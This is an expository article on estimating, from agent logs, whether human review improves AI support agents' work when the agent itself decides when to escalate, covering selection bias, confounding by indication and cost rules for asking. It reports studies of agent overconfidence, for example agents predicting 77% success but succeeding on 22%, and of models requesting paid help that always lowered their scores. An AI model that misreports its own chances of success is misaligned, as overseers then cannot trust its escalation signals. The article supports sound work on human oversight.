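# Estimating where human review improves the work of AI agents when the agent decides when to ask

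## Human review of AI agents and what its effect means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things such as look up an account, write to a customer or move money. Companies that run agents often use human review, in which a person checks some of these steps, corrects them or takes them over. Review takes staff time and does not always help, so an operator wants to know in which cases it improves the result. This is a question about cause and effect, and statistical methods for answering it, such as doubly robust estimation and causal forests, depend on knowing enough about why some cases were reviewed and others were not. Those reasons are hard to recover when the agent itself decides when to ask for help.

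In a test transcript in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer asks an AI support agent for a refund because a paid feature does not work. The agent verifies the account and finds a monthly charge of $899. It can refund at most $500 on its own, so it opens a high-priority ticket and tells the customer that a billing administrator will process the refund within one business day. If the charge had been $300, the agent could have issued the refund itself or still asked a person first.

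A run is the agent's whole attempt at the task. The moment before the refund is a decision point, where review could take place, and passing the step to a reviewer is an escalation. The reviewer can be a person or, as in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a stronger and more expensive model.

### What triggers an escalation

The simplest trigger for human review is a fixed rule. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a limit on failed attempts, so that a customer reaches a person if the agent still cannot understand them after several tries. It also recommends human oversight of risky actions such as cancelling orders or authorising large refunds. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* includes code for this, in which a developer marks the cancel-order tool as needing approval. When the agent calls the tool, the run pauses until a person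 or an automatic policy approves or rejects the call. The agent still has some influence over whether review happens, because the rule applies only if the agent proposes a cancellation.

A monitoring program can also trigger review. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe one at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. It monitors each of the agent's chats and flags those with a raised risk of failure, which a human supervisor then takes over and finishes.

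The supervisors at Taobao can also open a chat and step in on their own judgement, so the third trigger is a human who is watching. Programmers also step in while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is working. According to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), they interrupt it to supply missing technical context, or because it is slow or doing too much.

Finally, the agent itself can escalate by making a request. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code stops to offer a choice between approaches, clarify a vague instruction or get missing credentials. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, gives a customer support example in which a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a human colleague a question and provides a set of possible answers. If nobody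 replies within a set time, the agent goes ahead with a default. Because a request does not always lead to review, a log should record the two separately.

It should also record the trigger, which is not always obvious. In the $899 case, the escalation was based on a fixed limit, but it counts as a request because the agent applied the limit and opened the ticket. Triggers also differ in how much of their basis an analyst can see later. A rule about refund size depends on a number in the log. A supervisor may react to a customer's tone and write nothing down. An agent's request can depend on anything in the conversation and on whatever the model computes from it.

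### Two outcomes for every case

A case here is a single decision point in an agent's run. A run can contain several, and review at one can change what happens at the next, but one is enough to define the effect of review. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if a human reviews it and Y(0) if the agent continues alone. This notation is standard and appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The effect of review on the case is Y(1) − Y(0).

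Write D = 1 if review took place and D = 0 if it did not. The outcome in the log is then

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0),

which means that the log holds one of the two potential outcomes and never the other. Once the billing administrator has dealt with the $899 refund, nobody can go back and watch the agent deal with it alone. In a simulated environment a tester can get closer, by restarting the agent from a saved point with and without review. Real customers do not restart.

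One partial exception appears in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025), which studies classifiers that pass some inputs to a human expert, such as a hate-speech filter that leaves a small share of posts to moderators. If the classifier also labels the posts it passes on, and the analyst knows the correct labels, both outcomes are available for each of those posts. An agent's log rarely contains this much information. It may record the refund the agent was about to make, which an auditor can check against company policy, but it cannot show how the customer would have replied or whether they would have come back angry two days later. An agent that stopped because it had conflicting information may also not have proposed a refund.

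Y(1) also needs a definite meaning. If one reviewer reads the whole chat and another clicks "approve" after two seconds, "with review" covers two different treatments. IQSS's *Planning the Analysis*, a guide from a social science institute at Harvard, treats this as a failure of an assumption called consistency. The same assumption also requires that the treatment of one case not affect the outcomes of other cases. A busy review desk can easily violate this requirement, because other customers wait while a reviewer spends an hour on one disputed refund.

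### Four effects and the decisions they inform

Nobody can observe the effect of review on a single case, so analysts work with averages, which depend a good deal on which cases are included. The teaching post *Demystifying causal inference estimands* (2024) illustrates this with a small invented table. The example below applies the post's numbers to eight support cases, each scored for how well it ended. It replaces the post's old and young people with old and new customer accounts.

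| Case | Account | Review | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect | Score in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | yes | 80 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | old | yes | 75 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | old | yes | 85 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 4 | old | no | 70 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | new | yes | 75 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| 6 | new | no | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 7 | new | no | 90 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| 8 | new | no | 85 | 80 | 5 | 80 |

The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the expected value, or long-run average, is the mean over all eight cases, which is 5. It compares reviewing every case with reviewing none, so it helps in deciding whether to keep review as a general practice. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, recommend it to decision makers considering a universal policy.

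Most operators, though, already review some cases and want to know whether it is worth the effort. They need the average effect among reviewed cases, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], where the bar means "among cases with". In the table it is 8.75, which is the average amount per case that the operator would lose by withdrawing review from the cases that now get it. If those cases are the agent's requests, this average helps the operator decide whether to keep granting them. If rules and supervisors also send cases to review, the average must cover only the granted requests to inform that decision.

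Extending review to more cases is a different decision that depends on the average effect among unreviewed cases, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 0], which *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends for planning expansions. Here it is only 1.25, which suggests that the agent already picks most of the cases worth reviewing. But this average includes case 4, where review would have added 10 points, and case 7, where it would have subtracted 10, as can happen when a reviewer overrules a correct decision.

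To find cases like number 4 an operator needs the conditional effect, the average among cases that share certain recorded features:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

X stands for the recorded features, here the age of the account. The conditional effect is 10 for old accounts and 0 for new ones, so an operator with one spare reviewer should assign that person to old accounts. Adding features makes the groups narrower and the advice more specific, but leaves fewer cases in each group to learn from.

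The average effect of review combines the effects among reviewed and unreviewed cases, weighted by their shares of all cases. Half the cases in the table were reviewed, so the average is half of 8.75 plus half of 1.25, or 5. If the agent asked about only one case in twenty and both effects stayed the same, the average would drop to about 1.6, even though review would help the cases it asked about as much as before. An operator who looked only at the average might end useful reviews. The opposite mistake is to take 8.75 as the gain from reviewing every case.

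All of these calculations used invented columns. A real log has only the last column, and estimating the effect by subtracting that column's averages (78.75 with review, 80 without) gives the wrong sign.

### Propensity, unconfoundedness and overlap

To estimate any of the four effects from the last column, an analyst has to know or assume something about how cases came to be reviewed. Three terms describe this.

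The propensity is the probability that a case with given features gets review, e(X) = P(D = 1 | X). If 30 of every 100 refunds between $200 and $500 go to a person, and X records only the size band, the propensity for that band is 0.3.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case is reviewed is unrelated to how it would turn out with or without review. In symbols, Y(1) and Y(0) are independent of D given X. Suppose two $300 refunds have the same product, account age and complaint history. If the agent asks about one because the customer's story is inconsistent, and the log doesn't record that, the assumption fails. It can't be tested directly, as Young and Dillon stress, because a test would need the outcomes that nobody saw.

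Overlap is the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being reviewed and some chance of not being reviewed, 0 < e(X) < 1. The $500 limit violates this condition if the agent always follows it, because larger refunds then have a propensity of 1 and the log has no example of the agent settling one alone. An analyst can drop those refunds and study the rest, but the result then applies only to refunds up to $500.

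Somewhat weaker conditions are enough to answer whether to keep granting requests. Young and Dillon note that estimating the effect among treated units requires only that each kind of treated unit could also have gone untreated, and that the untreated outcome Y(0) is unrelated to treatment among similar units. For the refund agent, this means that cases which always go to review are still a problem for the estimate, but those which never go are not.

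### What to count as the outcome

So far Y has been just a score. In practice an operator has several candidates, and they can disagree about the same case.

The obvious measure is task success, such as whether the right customer got the right refund. In a test environment, a program can check this against a known answer. In live service, someone has to judge it, so companies often use substitutes. Wang and colleagues use three: how long the chat lasted, the customer's rating on a five-point scale, and whether the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Each is imperfect. Customers rated only 17% of the chats in their data, and customers who leave ratings may differ from the rest. A customer who does not come back may be satisfied or may have given up.

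Suppose a reviewer spots a false claim and refuses a refund that the agent would have paid. Review helped if we measure correct decisions or money saved. But the customer will probably leave a bad rating and write in again, so review did harm by those two measures. The measures can also disagree when the customer is honest. A customer with a broken feature may have to wait until the next business day for a refund that an agent with more authority would have paid in minutes.

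Harm avoided differs from success as a measure because it weights each error by the harm it does. Suppose review raises the chance of a correct decision by five percentage points for every refund, a wrong decision loses the whole sum, and each review costs $8 in staff time. Review then saves an average of $20 on a $400 refund, which justifies its cost, but only $2 on a $40 refund, which doesn't. An analysis of task success alone would show the same effect for both refunds and so give no reason to review one rather than the other. Some harms, such as a leak of account data, are so rare that a log may contain too few of them for any estimate, and these may be the harms for which the operator set up review.

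Drug regulators have dealt with this kind of ambiguity for years. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* summarises their guideline, which the American and European agencies have adopted, in five parts: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure and the handling of events that intervene after treatment starts. For the refund agent, the first four might be refund cases up to $500, review by a trained billing administrator compared with no review, a correct decision within seven days, and the difference in the share of correct decisions. The fifth is easy to forget, but some customers will close the chat while they wait for the reviewer, and the operator has to decide whether to count those cases as failures of review or drop them from the analysis. Dropping them would make review look better than it is, since the wait is part of its effect on customers.

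## Why escalated cases cannot simply be compared with the rest

In the table of eight support cases, the reviewed cases scored 1.25 points lower on average than the unreviewed ones, even though review had raised their scores by 8.75 points. A short derivation explains how both can be true. The difference an analyst can compute from a log is

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0].

The log holds Y(1) for a reviewed case and Y(0) for an unreviewed one, so this is the same as

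E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0].

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | D = 1], the average outcome the reviewed cases would have had if the agent had continued alone. The observed difference then equals

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]).

The term before the plus sign is the effect of review among reviewed cases. The term in brackets is the difference there would be between the two groups if nobody reviewed anything. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter, derives the same identity for hospital patients and calls this difference selection bias. In the eight-case table, the reviewed cases would have averaged 70 without review and the others averaged 80, so the bias is −10. Adding this to the review effect of 8.75 gives the observed difference of −1.25.

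The identity holds for any log, but an analyst can't use it to correct the comparison, because the log never contains E[Y(0) | D = 1].

An operator who wants the average effect over all cases must also account for the possibility that reviewed cases gain more from review than the others would. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* treats this as a bias separate from selection bias. Its size is the share of unreviewed cases times the gap between the two groups' effects. In the table, that is half of 8.75 − 1.25, or 3.75. Adding this and the selection bias of −10 to the average effect of 5 again gives the raw difference of −1.25.

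### Confounding by indication

If an agent asks for help mainly with cases it would get wrong, the selection bias is negative and review looks worse than it is. The same bias can arise when something other than the agent triggers the escalation. Wang and colleagues report that at Taobao, a monitoring program escalated 44% of the agent's chats because the customer's problem was beyond the agent's abilities.

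Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment also affects how the patient will fare. In a randomised trial, spironolactone, a drug for severe heart failure, cut the death rate by about 30%, and two other trials confirmed the benefit. In *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce the result from general practice records. They compared 4,412 patients, some who took the drug and some who did not, after matching them closely on age, illnesses, other medicines and much else. The patients on spironolactone died more often. This result was 6.4 standard errors away from the trial's, far more than chance would explain.

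Freemantle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors prescribed spironolactone based on how severe they judged the heart failure to be, using information that never reached the records. The matching would then have paired sicker patients with healthier ones whose records looked the same. The paper contrasts this with statins, which doctors tend to prescribe by calculating a patient's long-term risk. A study of statins based on similar records came close to the results of randomised trials. An agent's request for review resembles the decision to prescribe spironolactone, unlike a fixed limit on refund size, which is closer to the statin decision.

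*The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, explains that the size of this bias is hard to judge because it depends on the prognosis that an individual professional expects for an individual patient. An agent's doubt about a refund is similarly hard to assess if the log has no field for it.

Comparing escalated cases with the rest can still give sound evidence about effects unrelated to the agent's reasons for asking. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* points out that doctors cannot choose patients according to a side effect they don't foresee, such as a rash from a first dose of ampicillin, so ordinary records can give sound evidence about it. Similarly, an operator might learn from a log whether reviewers sometimes send a customer someone else's account details,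 provided that risk has nothing to do with why the agent asks. The log is less reliable for judging whether review leads to more correct refunds, since the agent probably asked because the refund might be wrong.

### The refund example

An invented set of 1,000 refund cases shows how large the distortion can be. The outcome is 1 if the refund decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Only the agent escalates cases, and a person reviews every case it escalates. The log records whether each case is easy or hard, but not whether the agent was confident or doubtful.

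| Kind of case | Cases | Escalated | Not escalated | Success without review | Success with review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 60 (10%) | 540 | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| Hard, agent confident | 200 | 60 (30%) | 140 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Hard, agent doubtful | 200 | 180 (90%) | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

Review helps in every row, and the agent asks for it most often where it helps most. The average effect of review is +0.086 over all 1,000 cases, +0.202 among the escalated cases and +0.036 among the rest.

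In the log, however, 71.2% of the 300 escalated cases ended in a correct decision, against 88.1% of the other 700. A simple comparison would suggest that review lowers the success rate by 0.169, or about 17 correct decisions per 100 reviews. Without review, the escalated cases would have succeeded only 51.0% of the time, so the selection bias is 0.510 − 0.881 = −0.371. By the identity, adding this bias to the effect of review on the escalated cases gives the observed difference, 0.202 − 0.371 = −0.169.

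Hard cases are more likely both to go to review and to fail. Since the log records difficulty, the obvious remedy is to compare reviewed and unreviewed cases of the same difficulty.

| Cases | Success with review, in the log | Success without review, in the log | Difference | True average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.712 | 0.881 | −0.169 | +0.086 |
| Easy | 0.96 | 0.95 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
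| Hard | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The estimate for easy cases is now correct. The estimate for hard cases is zero, although review adds 20 percentage points. Weighting the two estimates by the number of cases gives an adjusted average of +0.006, less than a tenth of the true average.

The exact zero comes from the agent's doubt, which is much more common among the escalated hard cases. *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (2026) studies the bias caused by an unrecorded factor like this. For a factor that is either present or absent, the bias is its effect on the outcome without treatment, multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. Without review, doubtful hard cases succeed 40 percentage points less often than confident ones. Doubt is present in 180 of the 240 escalated hard cases (75%) and in 20 of the 160 others (12.5%), so the bias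 is −0.40 × (0.75 − 0.125) = −0.25. This cancels the benefit of review, which raises the success rate of the escalated hard cases by 0.25 on average. The bias would disappear if doubt were unrelated to success or equally common in both groups, but neither will be true of an agent that asks sensibly.

The adjusted figures are in some ways more dangerous than the raw ones. A manager who hears that review ruins one refund in six will probably suspect the analysis, but "review makes little difference" sounds believable. The estimates also pass a check that Freemantle and colleagues recommend, which is whether the estimated effect stays similar at high and low propensities. The estimate for easy cases, which have a propensity of 0.1, differs by only 0.01 from the estimate for hard ones, which appear to have a propensity of 0.6.

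An analyst who relied on these figures would send reviewers to the easy cases. There, 100 extra reviews would produce one more correct refund, while 100 extra reviews of the hard cases that the agent now settles alone would produce 12 or 13 more. Ending review of the hard cases, which the estimate of zero seems to justify, would turn 60 correct refunds in every 1,000 cases into wrong ones.

### Why more data does not help

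A larger log reduces random error, which comes from having seen only some of the cases that could have occurred. It doesn't reduce selection bias, because the new cases reach review in the same way as the old ones. The 95% confidence interval for the simple comparison runs from about −0.23 to −0.11 with 1,000 refund cases, and from about −0.175 to −0.164 with 100,000. The narrower interval makes the estimate look more certain, but both intervals exclude the true effect.

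More data also makes the wrong advice about where to send reviewers look more certain. The adjusted estimates are 0.01 for easy cases and 0.00 for hard ones. With 1,000 cases, their margins of error are about 0.05 and 0.10, so a careful analyst would not rank easy cases above hard ones. With a million cases, the margins shrink to 0.002 and 0.003, and the same analyst would confidently make that incorrect ranking.

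*The Experimental Ideal* gives an example from an American health survey that rated health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 people who had recently stayed in hospital averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. The difference is almost 59 times its standard error, but it is very weak evidence about whether hospitals make people ill, since people who go to hospital are usually less healthy to begin with.

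Recording more features of each case can help in a way that adding more cases can't, but only if those features capture the reason for the selection. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, with about 7.9 billion observations, to test whether an analyst without the randomised control group could have found the same effects. They compared users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who happened not to see it, adjusting for more than 5,000 features of each user. Their better method was double machine learning, which is closely related to doubly robust estimation. For early outcomes such as page views, the experiments showed a median increase of 29%, but double machine learning estimated 83%. For purchases, the experiments showed 5% and double machine learning estimated 24%.

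Facebook's system chose who saw each advertisement in a separate auction, using data that advertising platforms usually don't keep, so Gordon and colleagues call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". An agent's request for review creates the same problem if it depends on something that was present during the run but missing from the log. In the refund example, adding one column for doubt would solve it. Comparing cases within each of the three rows would give the correct values of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30, though the last would rest on only 20 unreviewed cases. A real operator may be unable to obtain such a column, or to know whether it is the only one missing. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat recorded runs as a way to find places where intervention might help, but say the runs alone cannot establish its effect.

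### When the bias runs the other way

Confounding by indication can make an effect look too large as well as too small, as *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* notes about drug studies. The Facebook estimates were too large because the system tended to show advertisements to people already likely to respond.

An agent could produce the same pattern. Suppose the refund agent tends to ask for confirmation when a refund looks routine and to proceed alone when it is doubtful. With the same 1,000 cases and success rates, it escalates 90% of the easy cases, 30% of the hard ones where it is confident and 10% of those where it is doubtful. Reviewed cases now succeed 93.3% of the time and the others 55.0%. Review appears to raise the success rate by 38 percentage points, but it adds fewer than three to the cases that get it. An operator might hire more reviewers because of this,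 even though most of the cases the agent sends them are ones it would have handled correctly alone.

In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, selection bias seems to explain nearly all of one difference in survival. Among men who received a placebo, those who took at least 80% of their pills were 10.9 percentage points more likely to survive five years. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took them faithfully probably differed from the rest in other ways that helped them survive. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) report that their earlier reanalysis reduced the gap to 2.5 points. Their new main analysis adjusted for 39 features recorded at the start and for changes recorded at later visits, and it reduced the gap to about zero. Good records can evidently help remove a large bias. But the confidence interval around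 that estimate extends more than 12 points either way, and the researchers had a strong reason to expect zero, while an operator has no such benchmark for the effect of review.

Something similar may be happening in software. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Having at least one review was the strongest predictor of acceptance they measured. They suggest that reviewers spend their effort on changes that already look promising, and they make no causal claim. Review may also have helped. They read 60 changes more closely and found that in 32 of them, reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent revised its work in response. Projects accepted 30 of those 32. But reviewers may have given detailed feedback only on changes that were already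 nearly good enough.

The simple comparison can still be useful if an analyst knows the direction of the bias. If the escalated cases would have done worse than the others without review, the observed difference is a lower limit on the effect of review among reviewed cases. In the original refund example that limit is −0.169, which doesn't show whether review helped. A positive difference would be good evidence that review helped those cases.

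When a log pools cases that involved a person for different reasons, it may be hard to tell which way the comparison is biased. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But on the company's public API, which other firms use to build agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If harder tasks fail more often, including the agent's own questions would make human involvement look less useful than it is, while including the approvals and checks that people apply to simple tasks would make it look more useful.

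## Whether an agent's doubt marks the cases that review would help

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure chooses the right cases if reviewers can correct the decisions it doubts, as they could for many decisions in the refund example. But an agent can also be unsure about a case that no reviewer could settle, and then a request takes up staff time and changes little.

An agent's doubt, its chance of failing if it continues alone, and the gain from review are three different quantities. The agent may state its doubt as a number or show it by asking for review. If the agent is overconfident, its real chance of failing is higher than its doubt suggests. The gain from review depends on the reviewer as well as the agent.

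### When a request is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent decides a case correctly on its own, and q the probability that the decision is correct after review. A wrong decision costs c_w and a review costs c_l. If the agent goes ahead alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it asks, the expected cost is the price of the review plus the cost of any error that survives it, c_l + (1 − q)c_w. Asking is cheaper when

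c_l + (1 − q)c_w < (1 − p)c_w,

which rearranges to

q − p > c_l/c_w.

The left side is the conditional effect of review on the chance of a correct decision. At the earlier figure of $8 a review, this effect must exceed 2 percentage points for a $400 refund, and 20 percentage points for a $40 refund, to justify the cost of review.

With a perfect reviewer, q = 1 and the rule becomes p < 1 − c_l/c_w. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this threshold for a model that predicts human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. The person is always right there, because the correct answer is whatever the person would have chosen. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

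*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) allows for an imperfect reviewer, in this case a stronger model. At the end of a run, the threshold is q − c_l/c_w, the same as in the rule above. Shaikh assumes q is the same for every case, so the agent needs to know only its own chance of being right.

Earlier in a run, the agent can also keep working to see whether the case becomes clearer. Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries to compare two rules. The first rule weighed asking now only against finishing alone. It handed off 68% of the queries, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. The second rule also counted the value of waiting. It handed off 40% of the queries, and 96.0% of the final answers were correct.

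### Why the most doubtful cases may gain least

A reviewer's accuracy usually varies from case to case. An agent might handle two types of refund request. In the first, the customer says a feature never worked, the records are ambiguous and nobody can find out more. The agent is right 50% of the time, and review raises this to 52%. In the second, the answer depends on a contract that staff can open but the agent can't. The agent is right 85% of the time, and review raises this to 97%.

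A hundred reviews therefore produce 2 more correct decisions on the ambiguous cases or 12 more on the contract cases, but an agent that asks about its most doubtful cases will choose the ambiguous ones. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, the operator spends $500 on those hundred reviews to prevent $200 of errors. Spending the same $500 on contract cases would prevent $1,200 of errors. The threshold for a perfect reviewer also works badly here. It is 95%, so the agent would ask about both types of case.

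The agent's doubt correctly ranks cases by how much review would help if q falls by less than p as cases get harder. From the contract cases to the ambiguous ones, p falls by 35 percentage points and q by 45, so doubt ranks these two groups in the wrong order.

Another way to see this is to split the gain into the failures that help corrects and the successes it spoils, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, do. Write f for the agent's failure rate, r for the share of failures that help turns into successes, and d for the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

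gain = f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive only when f is greater than d/(r + d). If r and d are the same for all cases, the gain rises with the risk of failure, and an operator can rank cases by risk. The two refund types break this condition. If review never spoils a correct decision, it corrects 4% of the agent's errors on the ambiguous cases and 80% on the contract cases.

Vasudev and colleagues tested a program that watched agents work and predicted failure. Given a failing step and a successful one, it assigned the failing step the higher risk 94% of the time. When the predicted risk was high, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several facts, this help lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best. On simulated household tasks, where another agent failed about 89% of the time in a pilot, help corrected about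 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. At these rates, help raises the success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. In the full test on these tasks, the best-supported version of the help raised success by 2.8 percentage points.

With either kind of help, the agent learned only that it might be failing. A human reviewer who knows the answer should correct more failures and turn fewer successes into failures, so the break-even point for human review is probably much lower. But the experiment shows that predicting failure accurately is not enough to make help useful.

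### Measuring doubt and gain in the same runs

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from help directly. They took 1,864 recorded runs from three test environments, returned to every step except the last, gave the agent one of four kinds of automated help and let it finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations. In one kind of help, a stronger model wrote the next action. They also computed 14 measures of uncertainty for each step, mostly from the probabilities the agent's model assigned to its own words.

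In the main test environment, these measures together distinguished failing runs from successful ones moderately well: given one of each, they ranked the failing run as riskier up to 73% of the time. They were much worse at finding the step where help would do the most good. For one kind of help, Li and colleagues ranked steps by uncertainty and by measured gain, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The best measure was the probability the model gave to its own step being right. Its correlation was only 0.15 in the median failing run, and it was among the worst measures for spotting failing runs.

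The best step also differed among the four kinds of help, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. A measure computed from the agent alone cannot reflect differences between helpers. Human reviewers may differ less than these four methods do, but a billing specialist and a general support worker could easily be useful at different points in the same run.

Li and colleagues then trained a program to predict the measured gain from the same uncertainty measures. In 11 of 12 settings, it outperformed the strongest of five existing methods that use uncertainty as a trigger, by 2.9 points on average. This suggests that doubt is useful for predicting where help improves the work, but that an operator has to learn how to use it from cases where the gain is known.

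Doubt may be more reliable for choosing whole tasks than single steps. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate an agent's chance of finishing simulated household tasks. The estimates worked well for choosing which tasks to hand over completely, but badly for choosing individual steps. Help at a single step made the situation easier for a moment, but the agent then took over again and soon got stuck in the same way. In one run the agent repeated this cycle and did worse than when help came at random steps.

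### Targeting by risk in other fields

Other organisations with limited help to give have had to choose between the people most at risk and the people they can help most. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied reminders to renew financial aid applications, using experiments with over 53,000 college students in New York. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

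If a college can remind only some students to apply, the best policy Athey and colleagues found is to start with those who have a middling chance of applying and end with those who have the lowest chance. Reminding half the students in this order would have kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. They estimate that starting with the students least likely to apply would work very badly. Students who were no longer enrolled responded less, perhaps because a reminder can't do much for someone who has left college.

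A simple model that gave good results assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If it doubles the odds, a student with a 5% chance rises to 9.5%, one with a 50% chance rises to 67%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 97.4%. The gain is largest for students in the middle of the range. If review worked like this, the best cases to send would be those where the agent is about as likely to be right as wrong, and cases where it is almost certain to be wrong would be a poor use of a reviewer's time.

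Athey and colleagues cite similar evidence from business. Ascarza (2018) found that a customer-retention programme did considerably worse when it targeted the customers most likely to leave than when it targeted those on whom its estimated effect was largest. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) analysed the same choice in medicine, comparing whether to prioritise high-risk or high-benefit patients when treating high blood pressure.

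Choosing cases by risk can still work better when estimates of review's effect are poor. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) showed that targeting by the expected outcome without treatment can be effective when estimates of the treatment's effect are noisy. An operator may have thousands of unreviewed refunds that help show where the agent fails, but only a few dozen reviewed ones of each kind. Sending the riskiest cases to review may then be a sensible start, provided reviewers seem able to correct that sort of error.

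### How well agents judge their own chances

The rule for asking uses the agent's real chance of being right, which the agent has to estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 70% of the cases where it gives itself a 70% chance. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of tasks.

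Shaikh proves that if the agent uses the threshold described earlier, its misjudgements add at most the cost of an error times the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities to the cost per case. If an error costs $400 and the estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average, the misjudgements add at most $40 per case.

The serious mistakes are failures that look like successes. Shaikh added these to a simulation by giving some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. Disguising 30% of the failing cases this way lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked for help in 37% of cases instead of 47%, so an operator who counted requests might have concluded that it was coping better.

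DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju looked for overconfidence in eight language models. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. In most tests the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. The researchers used these tests to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, they could then infer the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate.

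By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual average of 78%, but in individual conditions the inferred figure was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for two models, which tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to perfect. Size didn't explain the differences, and models from the same family could have very different thresholds. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore see very different cases escalated, even with the same customers.

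Better instructions and longer reasoning improved the models' choices. When an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time. This rose to 76% when the prompt stated the costs, and to 87% when the model also reasoned for longer. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained almost nothing from the cost statement alone but rose from 62% to 79% with both changes. After further training on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made essentially no mistakes, even on a type of decision that was not in the training data. It made the cheaper choice only about 84% of the time when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, which a refund agent rarely has.

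### Whether agents consider the reviewer and the cost

Even a well-calibrated agent can make poor decisions about when to ask if it ignores how much the reviewer can help and what the review costs. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied these factors. Seven models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could pay to consult an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and price.

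All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but the expert's accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. Under the cost rule, when help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the share of questions on which they asked by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

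The size of the penalty for asking also had little effect. Under the largest penalty, a correct answer from the expert earned fewer points than a wrong answer without help, so asking always lowered the score. The models still asked on between 21% and 94% of the questions. In a wider test of 46 models, including some of OpenAI's GPT-6 series, 16 asked more than half the time under that penalty.

In a separate test, You et al. had a simple program outside the model apply the cost rule to the same answers. The program scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. It did equally well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence on each question, so the improvement apparently came from taking the expert and the price into account. The test used single questions with a stated price, and an agent partway through a long task may behave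 differently. But the result gives operators a reason to treat a request for review as evidence of doubt and to decide separately whether to grant it.

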